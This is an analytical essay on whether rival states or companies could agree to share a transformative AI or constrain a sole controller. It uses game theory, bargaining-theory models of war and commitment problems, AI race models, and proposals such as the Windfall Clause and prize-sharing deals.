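# Whether human coordination would hold if one actor controlled a powerful AI

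## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and states at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study its politics disagree about how many parties would end up holding it. Several companies and states might have systems of similar strength. Or there might be *sole control*: one person, company or state (the *controller*) decides what the most capable AI does, and no one else has a comparable system. One argument for taking sole control seriously starts a long way from computing, with the ordinary observation that people fail to cooperate:

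1. People often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain.
2. A transformative AI raises the stakes, and it can shift power between parties quickly.
3. So an agreement to share it fairly is hard to reach, and hard to keep once the parties have reached it.
4. So one party may take sole control.
5. The rest may then be unable to constrain that party, because constraining it would again require them to act together.

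The argument's conclusion is that a bad outcome is possible, with no estimate of how probable it is. Most of the dispute is about step 2 and whether step 4 follows from step 3.

For step 2, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor with sufficiently powerful AI could permanently secure its dominance over everyone else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses the AI race as a coordination failure, contrasts this with ordinary competition over productivity, where firms keep roughly proportional positions. But the same paper adds that a decisive lead may be temporary, that several actors may develop the technology within a short time of one another, and that espionage or independent discovery may make it impossible to monopolise.

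Those doubts apply most strongly to the move to step 4. A failure to agree leads directly to a race, which can end with several actors controlling powerful AI. Sole control also requires one developer to have a large and durable lead. Whether any developer has one is a question of fact that no theory of cooperation can settle.

Step 2 could matter even if nobody ever got such a lead. A government may take extreme preventive action merely because it believes a rival is about to dominate it, as Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals.

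### Sole control is not yet domination

Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom come up constantly in this debate, and neither means quite the same as sole control.

The older term is *singleton*. Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a note based on informal remarks he had published in 2002, and a philosophy journal printed the note in 2006. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that everyone follows because everyone enforces it, so a singleton need not have a controller. Sole control of an AI does not automatically produce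 a singleton, since a company could own the only transformative AI in the world and still answer to courts, tax inspectors and an army it does not command.

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a stricter version that also requires the holder to be able to sustain its position indefinitely. The difference matters if rivals can catch up after a few years.

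Step 5 requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and sole control of a powerful AI might provide much less than that. Mateusz argues that even a much more powerful actor often can't subdue its opponent. He cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The gap in power would have to be larger than in any of these cases.

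These cases seem weaker than they look. The invasion of Iraq removed the government it targeted, but the attempt to build a stable order afterwards failed. Mateusz concedes that industrial countries have little to gain on North Sentinel. He also tests whether the stronger side can impose its will *at an acceptable moral cost*, a test that a ruthless controller would meet more easily. Patell and Guest's objection is probably better. An actor trying to dominate a nuclear-armed state must first reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can bear, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

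It also matters who exactly the controller is. In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants argued over whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945. One thought that a few atom bombs, quickly replenished, could have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, argued that even if the country could have dominated the world, any small group inside it would have struggled to do so. AI might change this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever runs a state's most powerful system uses it against the state's own political and military authorities. So "a state has sole control" can leave open which people have that control, and those people could change suddenly.

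### Two questions in one argument

Steps 3 and 5 are both claims that people fail to act together. Step 3 is about whether rival parties can agree to share the AI before anyone controls it, while step 5 is about whether everyone else can constrain the controller afterwards.

The answers can differ. Suppose two states refuse every treaty and race to build a powerful AI, and one of them wins. Its AI runs on chips from foreign suppliers and electricity from power stations staffed by its own citizens. If the suppliers and staff stop work together, the winner has to bargain, even though nobody had agreed on anything beforehand. Suppose instead that the two states sign a generous treaty in good faith, but the winner's AI soon makes its own chips and runs its own power stations. The states reached an agreement easily, but no one can enforce it any more.

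There is a fairly good case that agreement should be easier beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, imagines the United States and China making a binding deal before either has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the deal the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. (Such an arrangement, made in advance to give the losers of a technology race part of the winner's gains, is *prize-sharing*.) Both should want it, the paper argues, because a guarantee of 20% of all power and resources is worth more to each of them than a 20% chance of 100%. In symbols, with *u* for how much a party values a share:

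u(20%) > 0.2 × u(100%) + 0.8 × u(0%)

This holds for any party that values the first slice more than later slices of the same size. It fails for a leader who wants supremacy for its own sake. It also requires real uncertainty about who will win. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that this uncertainty exists because no actor in the race knows that it will win. Once the race is over, the uncertainty is gone and the winner no longer has that incentive to share, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says.

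That proposal depends mainly on the promises being binding. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. This connects the two questions, because people have little reason to trust the winner's promises beforehand unless they expect to be able to punish a breach afterwards.

When a deal is made affects its terms as well as its chances of success. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers humans bargaining with AIs. It concludes that a way to enforce promises is most likely to work if the weaker side sets it up while it still has leverage, and that its terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. The same logic seems to apply to a human controller, though the paper does not model one. Bostrom made a related remark in his note on singletons, that a singleton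 people create in advance could distribute benefits more equitably than one that forms when a single party pulls ahead.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours observes in *Extreme power concentration* that preventing such concentration is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most people who are powerful today. A shared interest is not enough, although it might be grounds for optimism, particularly as rulers have so far needed other people to carry out their orders. The article warns that people could become less able to understand what is happening and act on their interests if progress is very fast or if those seeking power hide what they are doing.

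### Two ways of failing to act together

People can fail to act together for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

In a *cooperation problem*, each party gains by defecting, though all would be better off if none did. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses as a simple model of exchange, information sharing and joint production. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or break an agreement to share what they build. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only their ranking matters.

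| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking it whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Changing the payoffs helps, for example through a penalty that someone can impose or the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. Trust does not help, because even a developer who is certain that the other will keep its word still does better by cheating.

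In a *coordination problem*, each party wants to act only if enough others act too. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a controller has ordered two military commanders, A and B, to suppress a protest.

| | B refuses (stag) | B obeys (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses (stag)** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
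| **A obeys (hare)** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither commander is tempted to betray the other here, because each wants to refuse if the other will. But refusing alone is a disaster, so each commander's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If A thinks B will refuse with probability *p*, then refusing is worth 3*p* to A and obeying is worth 2, so A refuses only if *p* is above two thirds. Coordination is harder with more commanders. Suppose there are ten with the same payoffs, refusal works only if all ten refuse, and each thinks every other commander is 95% likely to refuse, independently of the rest. The chance that the other nine all refuse is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, which is below two thirds, so all ten obey despite their confidence in one another. A public signal could be enough to lead them to refuse instead, if everyone sees it and sees that the others see it.

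Bargaining beforehand is sometimes a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and resistance afterwards is sometimes a cooperation problem rather than a stag hunt. Two governments face a stag hunt if each would honour a treaty as long as the other did. Resistance that takes thousands of people is a cooperation problem because one person's absence rarely changes the result, so each has a reason to stay at home and let others run the risk.

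The controller can also change the payoffs. Suppose it takes 1.5 from B's payoff for obeying and adds it to A's. Obeying is now worth 3.5 to A, more than A could get by refusing even with B's help. B sees that A will obey, and obeys too, because 0.5 is better than the 0 B would get by refusing alone. In this strategy, called *divide and conquer*, a ruler takes from some people and pays others part of the proceeds not to resist.

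### What "fair sharing" could mean

Step 3 refers to sharing the AI fairly, but people often mean different things by such phrases. *Democratising AI* (2023) found that AI companies used "democratisation" for at least four things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of profits, and wider influence over its governance. These can conflict. If the public wants to restrict access to some systems, following its wishes on governance means fewer people can develop AI. Three meanings matter most for the argument above.

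One is a share of the wealth. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three routes to sharing benefits between countries: sharing resources, access to AI systems, and profits. Access to a powerful system gives a country some power as well as income, at least until the owner switches the system off.

Another is a say in decisions about what the AI does and who may use it. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) separates this from wealth by listing "allocation" and "process" as different policy aims.

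The least demanding guarantee is protection from being made worse off. Patell and Guest are concerned with its most extreme violation, using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival, which they call *trampling*. A controller could promise never to trample anyone and still offer others no money or vote.

An outcome can meet one of these standards and fail another. A controller might pay every person on Earth a comfortable income without consulting any of them. A world assembly in which everyone has a vote might use its majority to strip a minority of its property. Whether people have been protected also depends on the baseline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how one nation or company could grab the resources of the solar system first and come to dominate everyone else completely, without making any other country poorer in absolute terms.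 Measured by income, no country has lost anything, but one that can no longer defend itself surely has. Whether many possible deals look fair will depend on whether that loss counts.

### What the evidence can show

Nobody has ever had sole control of a transformative AI, so all the evidence on the argument is indirect.

Theory and formal models can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and which assumption it depends on. The ten commanders above obey because refusal works only if all ten refuse. If seven were enough, they would very likely refuse, but a model can't establish how many refusals would be needed in reality. In simulation games, people play the parts of governments or companies and can make moves that no modeller thought of, but they bear none of the consequences.

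Participants' choices in laboratory experiments have consequences, though small ones. Researchers can assign the role of controller at random, which lets them isolate the role's effect on behaviour. But the participants are usually strangers dividing modest sums for about an hour, a situation very different from that of a head of state with an army.

Historical cases involve real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. They can show that something is possible, e.g. that a state with a decisive weapon held back, or that a population brought down a ruler. They are much less useful for estimating how likely these outcomes are, because the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. Every past ruler also depended on human labour, and transformative AI might remove that dependence.

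The conduct of today's AI developers and governments is evidence about the actual parties, but it comes from a period when none of them has sole control and keeping a promise may still require little sacrifice. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive actor could feign restraint until it had the power to stop pretending, and that even sincere intentions can change as an actor nears dominance. A promise kept now is therefore only weak evidence for relying on similar promises later, though a broken one is fairly strong evidence against doing so.

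## Theory: why rivals may fail to agree on sharing

The claim that rivals will struggle to agree on sharing a powerful AI resembles a problem in the study of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments could save lives and money by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that the war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments so often fail to reach such agreements.

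In his simplest example, two parties bargain over $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning everything. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31. More generally, suppose A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A and B the shares *c*(A) and *c*(B) of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

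*p* − *c*(A) and *p* + *c*(B)

Whenever fighting would use up lives or resources, there is some division of the prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. To show this, Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like.

For AI, "fighting" can stand for any wasteful or harmful way of settling who ends up in control, including war, sabotage, and a race in which developers cut corners on safety. If a race wastes money and makes accidents more likely, there should be some division of the benefits that every developer prefers to racing.

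Fearon identified three things that could stop rational leaders from finding that division: private information, stakes they cannot divide, and commitment problems. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm, though he thought both important in practice. Both probably matter here too. For example, a chief executive might gain a great deal from winning a race whose risks fall mostly on the public.

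### What each side hides

Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and each can get better terms by misleading the other. If both parties in the $100 example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can give them both that much.

Talking may not help rivals reach an agreement. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's forces, and that if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work.

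The developer of a powerful AI would be in a similar position. It could prove its lead by showing a rival what its unreleased systems can do, but the demonstration might help the rival catch up. A developer that is behind has a reason to bluff. So the private information explanation seems to apply well to AI.

Private information may not be the main source of disagreement, though. Two fully rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds, but Fearon suggested that leaders may disagree mostly because the problem is too complicated for them. He knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning because their opponent stood firm. Complexity seems even more likely to cause disagreement about AI, since people who have seen the same results disagree about what the next generation of systems will do. Letting rivals inspect each other's laboratories wouldn't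 settle that.

### Whether the parties can divide control

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars with each other by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Income from an AI and access to it are easy to divide, but control is harder. Votes and vetoes can divide control to some extent, though only one party can have sole control, much as only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War.

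Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility doesn't explain conflict even when the prize can't be divided. If A would win a war for the throne with probability 70%, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds. Each would have the same chance of winning, and both would avoid the damage of a war. But the loser of the lottery could still start a war, so the real obstacle is that the sides can't commit to accepting the result. In a lottery for sole control of an AI, the loser would also have to rely on the winner's promises afterwards.

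Sharing the technology can also change who is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Giving a rival advanced chips might have the same effect. Powell's result, which builds on a model of Fearon's, is fairly reassuring. If every small concession shifts the odds of victory only slightly, the parties keep making concessions and never fight. A fight is certain only if a single concession causes a big jump in the odds. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the stakes, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points when *d* is 20%.

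Powell thought jumps this large were less plausible for territory. Whether they are plausible for AI may depend on what the parties share. An owner can ration access by the hour and cut it off, but sharing a copy of the model could be a large jump, because the recipient can run it on its own chips and the owner can't take it back.

### Promises with no one to enforce them

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of future dealings often makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't help here, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. An AI race is like this only if the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage. If the loser can catch up or hit back, the prospect of future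 dealings can again support cooperation.

A shift of power over time causes a related problem, which probably fits AI best. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise to stay moderate, but once it is strong it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, and may not expect an attack at all. So a government could be quite sure that its rival was peaceful and still have a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres.

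Powell showed that a single condition covers the gunslingers, the declining state and the concession that strengthens an opponent. Bargaining breaks down when

rise in what the growing side could get by force > everything there is to divide − what the two sides could get by force today

The right-hand side is the surplus that peace creates. If power shifts by more than this surplus, the side gaining power cannot credibly promise enough to compensate its rival for waiting.

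The same difficulty exists inside a country. The Coase theorem holds that people with clear property rights and no transaction costs will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the rights. A political version would imply that societies adopt the most productive policies, whoever is in power, and then share the gains. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argued that this fails because the state enforces most contracts and no one can enforce the state's own. Rulers can't commit to not using their power later, and if they give it up, citizens can't commit to paying the compensation they promised.

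Acemoglu's point about compensation applies to a controller that offers to place its AI under public control in exchange for money and immunity from prosecution. Once it has handed over control, it cannot make anyone honor the bargain, so it may keep the AI even if it would rather have the money.

Some experimental evidence supports the importance of commitment. *The Political Coase Theorem* tested Acemoglu's idea in the laboratory and found that more opportunities to commit led to better outcomes for the group, including when some players had more of them than others.

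None of this makes failure inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. Fearon accepts that a constant feature of world politics, such as the lack of a world government, can't explain why one negotiation fails and another succeeds. He also doubts that Germany's fear of a stronger Russia was enough to cause the First World War. It is more useful to ask how fast power would shift and how much damage a conflict would do.

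### A ten-year example

Suppose A and B divide 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, but the fight destroys 20% of the total, so each expects 0.5 × 800 = 400. But A's AI is improving quickly, and if B waits a year, B's chance of winning will fall to 5%.

After that year, 900 remains to be divided, or 720 if they fight. B could then expect only 0.05 × 720 = 36 from fighting, so A needs to concede only 36 over the nine years. Even if A gives B the whole 100 in the first year, B gets at most 136 by waiting. So B fights, although a binding 50-50 split would have given each of them 500.

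A might be more generous than it has to be, but in Powell's analysis there is a limit to what it can credibly promise, because A could always get 0.95 × 720 = 684 from the last nine years by fighting. That leaves at most 216 for B. Adding the first year's 100 brings B's total to 316, still less than 400.

Three changes would restore a deal:

| | B fights now | Most B can get by waiting | Least A must give B over ten years |
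|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 400 | 136 | No deal |
| **B's chance falls by 5 points a year** | 400 | 424 | 400 |
| **An outsider enforces a 50-50 split** | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| **Fighting destroys 80%** | 100 | 109 | 100 |

(Except in the enforced split, the table assumes that A concedes only as much as it must after the first year.)

In the slower version, B's chance of winning still falls to 5%, but over nine years. A can keep the peace by giving B 76 in the first year, 68 in the second, and so on down to 4 in the last. No amount exceeds the 100 available that year. A could also slow the shift deliberately. B would be willing to wait if A handed over enough capability to keep B's chance in the second year at 42%. Fearon notes a historical parallel in "compensation", the practice by which a European state that gained territory was expected to allow others matching gains.

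The outside enforcer doesn't have to be perfect. If B receives 50 in the first year, and 36 over the remaining years if enforcement fails, it accepts the even split as long as it thinks enforcement is at least 76% likely to work.

Making conflict more destructive can prevent a war but still lead to an unfair agreement. When fighting destroys 80%, B waits, but only because fighting has become so bad for it. A can then keep the peace by giving B 100 out of the 1,000, which few people would call fair sharing.

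### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

In the example, both parties know that A will pull ahead. Suppose instead they know only that one of them will pull ahead next year, and that each is equally likely to do so. If they split the first year's 100 evenly, each can expect 50, plus an even chance of 864 or 36 later. That comes to 500, more than the 400 from fighting, so they have no reason to fight yet.

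This is a limited reason for optimism. Uncertainty about who will pull ahead prevents a fight for a year, but the winner still takes 864 of the remaining 900. The uncertainty also has to last, because B prefers to fight once its chance of pulling ahead falls below about 32%, even if A offers it the whole of the first year.

To share the later gains as well, the parties need a prize-sharing deal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the case for such a deal with a numerical example. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so *r* units are worth log₁₀(*r*) to it. The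 gamble is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000 units.

A deal therefore has to pay the two sides only 200 units between them to beat the gamble, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict:

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
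| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

An even split appeals to both sides as long as the American chance of winning the race is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they could still agree on an uneven split. Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected surplus, because news can make the race more or less even, and the parties would lose more from a less even race than they would gain from a more even one. The leader might still want to hold out for better terms, but the side that is behind can offer it a larger share to settle early.

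On these assumptions, a deal is also fairly robust to overconfidence. If both countries thought they had a 90% chance of winning, each would accept as few as 3,981 units, and there would be enough for both. No split would satisfy both once each was more than about 92% confident. But these figures depend on the logarithm, which makes later units worth far less than the first.

Forethought is much less confident that anyone could enforce the deal. It considers several possibilities:

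- The two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations. This requires each to see what the other is doing, to care enough about the future, and to be unable to win with a single violation. The decisive technologies might be easy to build up in secret.
- They could agree for a limited period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. But the stronger party would get better terms at the renegotiation, so both might race to be stronger by then.
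- Each could install AI systems that punish its own violations. The other side would have to verify that these systems really do this.
- They could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either of them. Capturing that force would then be extremely valuable, unless its designers could make it tamper-proof.

Growing in step may also be expensive. Powell shows that a state may choose war over peace if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A permanent balance between two rapidly growing AI powers might create similar pressure.

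The paper is still more hopeful than not about a deal between great powers, and notes that a deal can be worth making even if it might collapse. The other main concern it raises is that people would be deciding before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for very little. Forethought suggests safeguards such as a cap on how much anyone can sign away and a way to void agreements that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. These would help, but a winner could also escape a deal by influencing whoever decides whether to void it.

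Another problem with a deal between two great powers is that it protects only them. Splitting the future evenly between Washington and Beijing would be much less concentrated than giving it all to one of them, but it would guarantee nothing to the rest of the world, because the rest of the world doesn't have a 50% chance of winning to bargain with.

### Whether such an agreement would survive

Even parties who want to keep an agreement may find that its terms no longer make sense. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* studies this problem for agreements made before advanced AI exists. The parties don't know which future will occur, they can't list all the possible futures, and the one they get may be deeply unfamiliar. For example, a promise of 20% of a company's profits could become worthless if the company's AI earned money in a form other than profits.

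O'Keefe's main proposal is that the parties agree in advance to be bound by certain decisions made later, when people know more. For instance, they could set a general standard instead of a precise rule and name an arbitrator to apply it. He also discusses options, renegotiation, and legal doctrines that release parties from their obligations when circumstances change dramatically.

Those doctrines exist for good reasons. O'Keefe gives the example of a business that rented a neon sign before wartime restrictions on lighting at night made it useless. But transformative AI would change circumstances about as dramatically as anything could, and a winner looking for an excuse not to honor the agreement might well cite it. It would be sensible for the parties to state in the agreement that they made it to cover exactly this change.

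Acemoglu's problem remains however well an agreement is drafted, because someone has to enforce an arbitrator's ruling against the controller. Enforcement is most likely when the controller is a company, because a state may still be able to compel it. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that AI systems designed to obey the law could make such agreements more reliable, since the company's AI would refuse to hide earnings or corrupt the arbitration. It concedes that the result would probably not be completely reliable. If the controller is a government, it may be able to change the law that its AI follows.

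### Whether abundance makes sharing cheap

Perhaps enforcement matters less than this implies. A winner made extremely rich by AI might share simply because sharing would cost it so little.

We can test this with Forethought's numbers. If a winner with 10,000 units gives away 100, the value it gets from its units falls from 4 to about 3.996, a loss of roughly 0.1%. The loser goes from 1 unit to 101, which raises its value from 0 to about 2. The winner would make this gift even if it cared about the loser only 1/400 as much as about itself. This is probably the best reason to expect that people wouldn't starve under a controller.

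This argument requires the winner to care at least a little about the loser, and it predicts only a small share. A winner who cares 1% as much about the loser as about itself would give away about 1% of what it has. The loser would then be a hundred times richer than if it had only its 1 unit, but entirely at the winner's mercy.

Some goods stay scarce however much an AI produces. Status depends partly on rank, so a controller who wants to be the richest can't share that position. Security can also be scarce, because whatever lets others defend themselves may also let them threaten the controller. Control is scarce too, because a controller who gives others a real vote can be outvoted. So abundance makes it easy to share income, but it helps much less with giving others a say in decisions or protection that doesn't depend on the controller's goodwill.

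Greater wealth may not make the winner more willing to share if its ambitions grow with its resources. Someone who wants to fill as many star systems as possible with their preferred kind of civilisation loses 1% of what they care about by giving away 1% of the stars. In Acemoglu's model, abundance can also make promises harder to keep. The ruler honours an agreement with the citizens only if current output isn't too large, because otherwise seizing everything is worth more than continued cooperation.

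### Trade between people with different values

Differences in values can make sharing easier, because the parties may want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value is partial agreement on ethics, combined with trade or compromise between those who still disagree. It adds that this would work only under the right conditions.

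The essay gives reasons to doubt that everyone will come to agree. People with very different values agree today that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will pursue what they value for its own sake, and they may differ enormously about what that is. Several readers of earlier drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and then doing it, but Forethought argues against expecting this.

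Its 2026 paper gives an example of how trade could work instead. Ava and Ben each expect 50 units of resources. Ava believes there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether the theory is true. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if it is true, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is false. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the expected value of Ava's holdings nearly doubles.

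Two parties of equal size can't gain much more than this, since Ava can at most double her holdings by buying everything Ben has. Both also need something to sell, and if one actor controls the AI, the others may have nothing that actor wants.

Threats are a more serious difficulty. Suppose B abhors some use of resources so strongly that it would give up 20 units to prevent it. A has no interest in that use but could carry it out with 1 unit. If A makes a believable threat to do so, B may hand over the 20 units, which leaves B worse off than if the two could not deal with each other at all. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, both lose. Voluntary deals are usually defended because they leave everyone better off, but this one does not, because A created the danger that B is trying to avoid.

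Better commitment technology could make this worse. An AI that reliably carries out its owner's promises could do the same with its owner's threats, even those the owner would later prefer to abandon. The parties would therefore want the agreement that divides the resources to rule out extortion too, and to be in force before either of them owns such a system.

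## Formal models and simulation games: whether promised sharing slows a race

Much of the later work on AI races refers to *Racing to the Precipice*, a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In the model, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, several teams compete to build transformative AI first. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

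If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing to another team is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The most safety the leader can afford makes these equal:

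*s* = Δ / *e* (or full safety, if Δ is at least *e*)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Two equally capable teams with any enmity give up safety entirely.

The table shows the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from zero to a ceiling. With a higher ceiling, the teams' capabilities usually differ more, so the leader has more room to be careful.

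| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling 0.5, enmity 1** | 83% | 92% |
| **Ceiling 0.5, enmity 0.5** | 67% | 83% |
| **Ceiling 2, enmity 1** | 42% | 67% |
| **Ceiling 2, enmity 0.5** | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk because the gap between the two most capable teams tends to shrink. Information can raise it too. If the two teams in the top row knew nobody's capability, not even their own, the risk would be 75% instead of 83%. Teams without this information choose a moderate level of safety, but teams that know they are closely matched abandon nearly all of it.

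That result counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI would lead states to misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. The two claims could both be true, since openness might make a war less likely but an accident more likely.

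### The Windfall Clause

Enmity depends partly on what the winner does with the prize, so a promise to share it should make teams more careful. One such promise is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, mainly to make the outcome fairer. A company that signs it agrees to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise looks cheap to the company when it signs, because it probably doesn't expect to make that much.

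Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model to see whether it would also improve safety. As an example, suppose the same leader has a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and every team values money spent on the chosen causes 60% as much as money it keeps.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
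| **50%** | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| **71%** | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Even the likely winner does better by pledging most of the prize, because it becomes much more likely to avoid a disaster and keep the rest. This works only if the teams care about the causes that receive the donations. If they didn't, the pledge would shrink the winner's and losers' payoffs in the same proportion, and safety would stay at 0.40.

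Bova and colleagues found that companies would gain from joining an agreement in a wide range of cases, and more often when the competition was more dangerous. A company might still prefer to stay out while its rivals signed, since it would benefit from their caution anyway. The researchers suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

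A more recent model gives a much less encouraging answer about how much sharing is necessary. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two parties that could each deploy AGI now. The May 2026 draft uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of an AGI that works as intended.
- π is the probability that it does.
- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each party.
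- *I* is what the party that deploys first has to spend.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the other party.

The party that deploys first can expect

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the party that lets its rival go first can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, because an AI that escapes control harms everyone regardless of who built it. When a party compares the two options, the term cancels. Deploying first is better whenever

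*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and *D* has disappeared.

Suppose π is 50%, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and the loser gets nothing. A party will then deploy once *V* passes 20. If *V* is 60, deploying is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, which is better than the −50 the party gets if it lets the rival deploy instead. Both parties would be better off if nobody deployed, but neither can bring that about alone.

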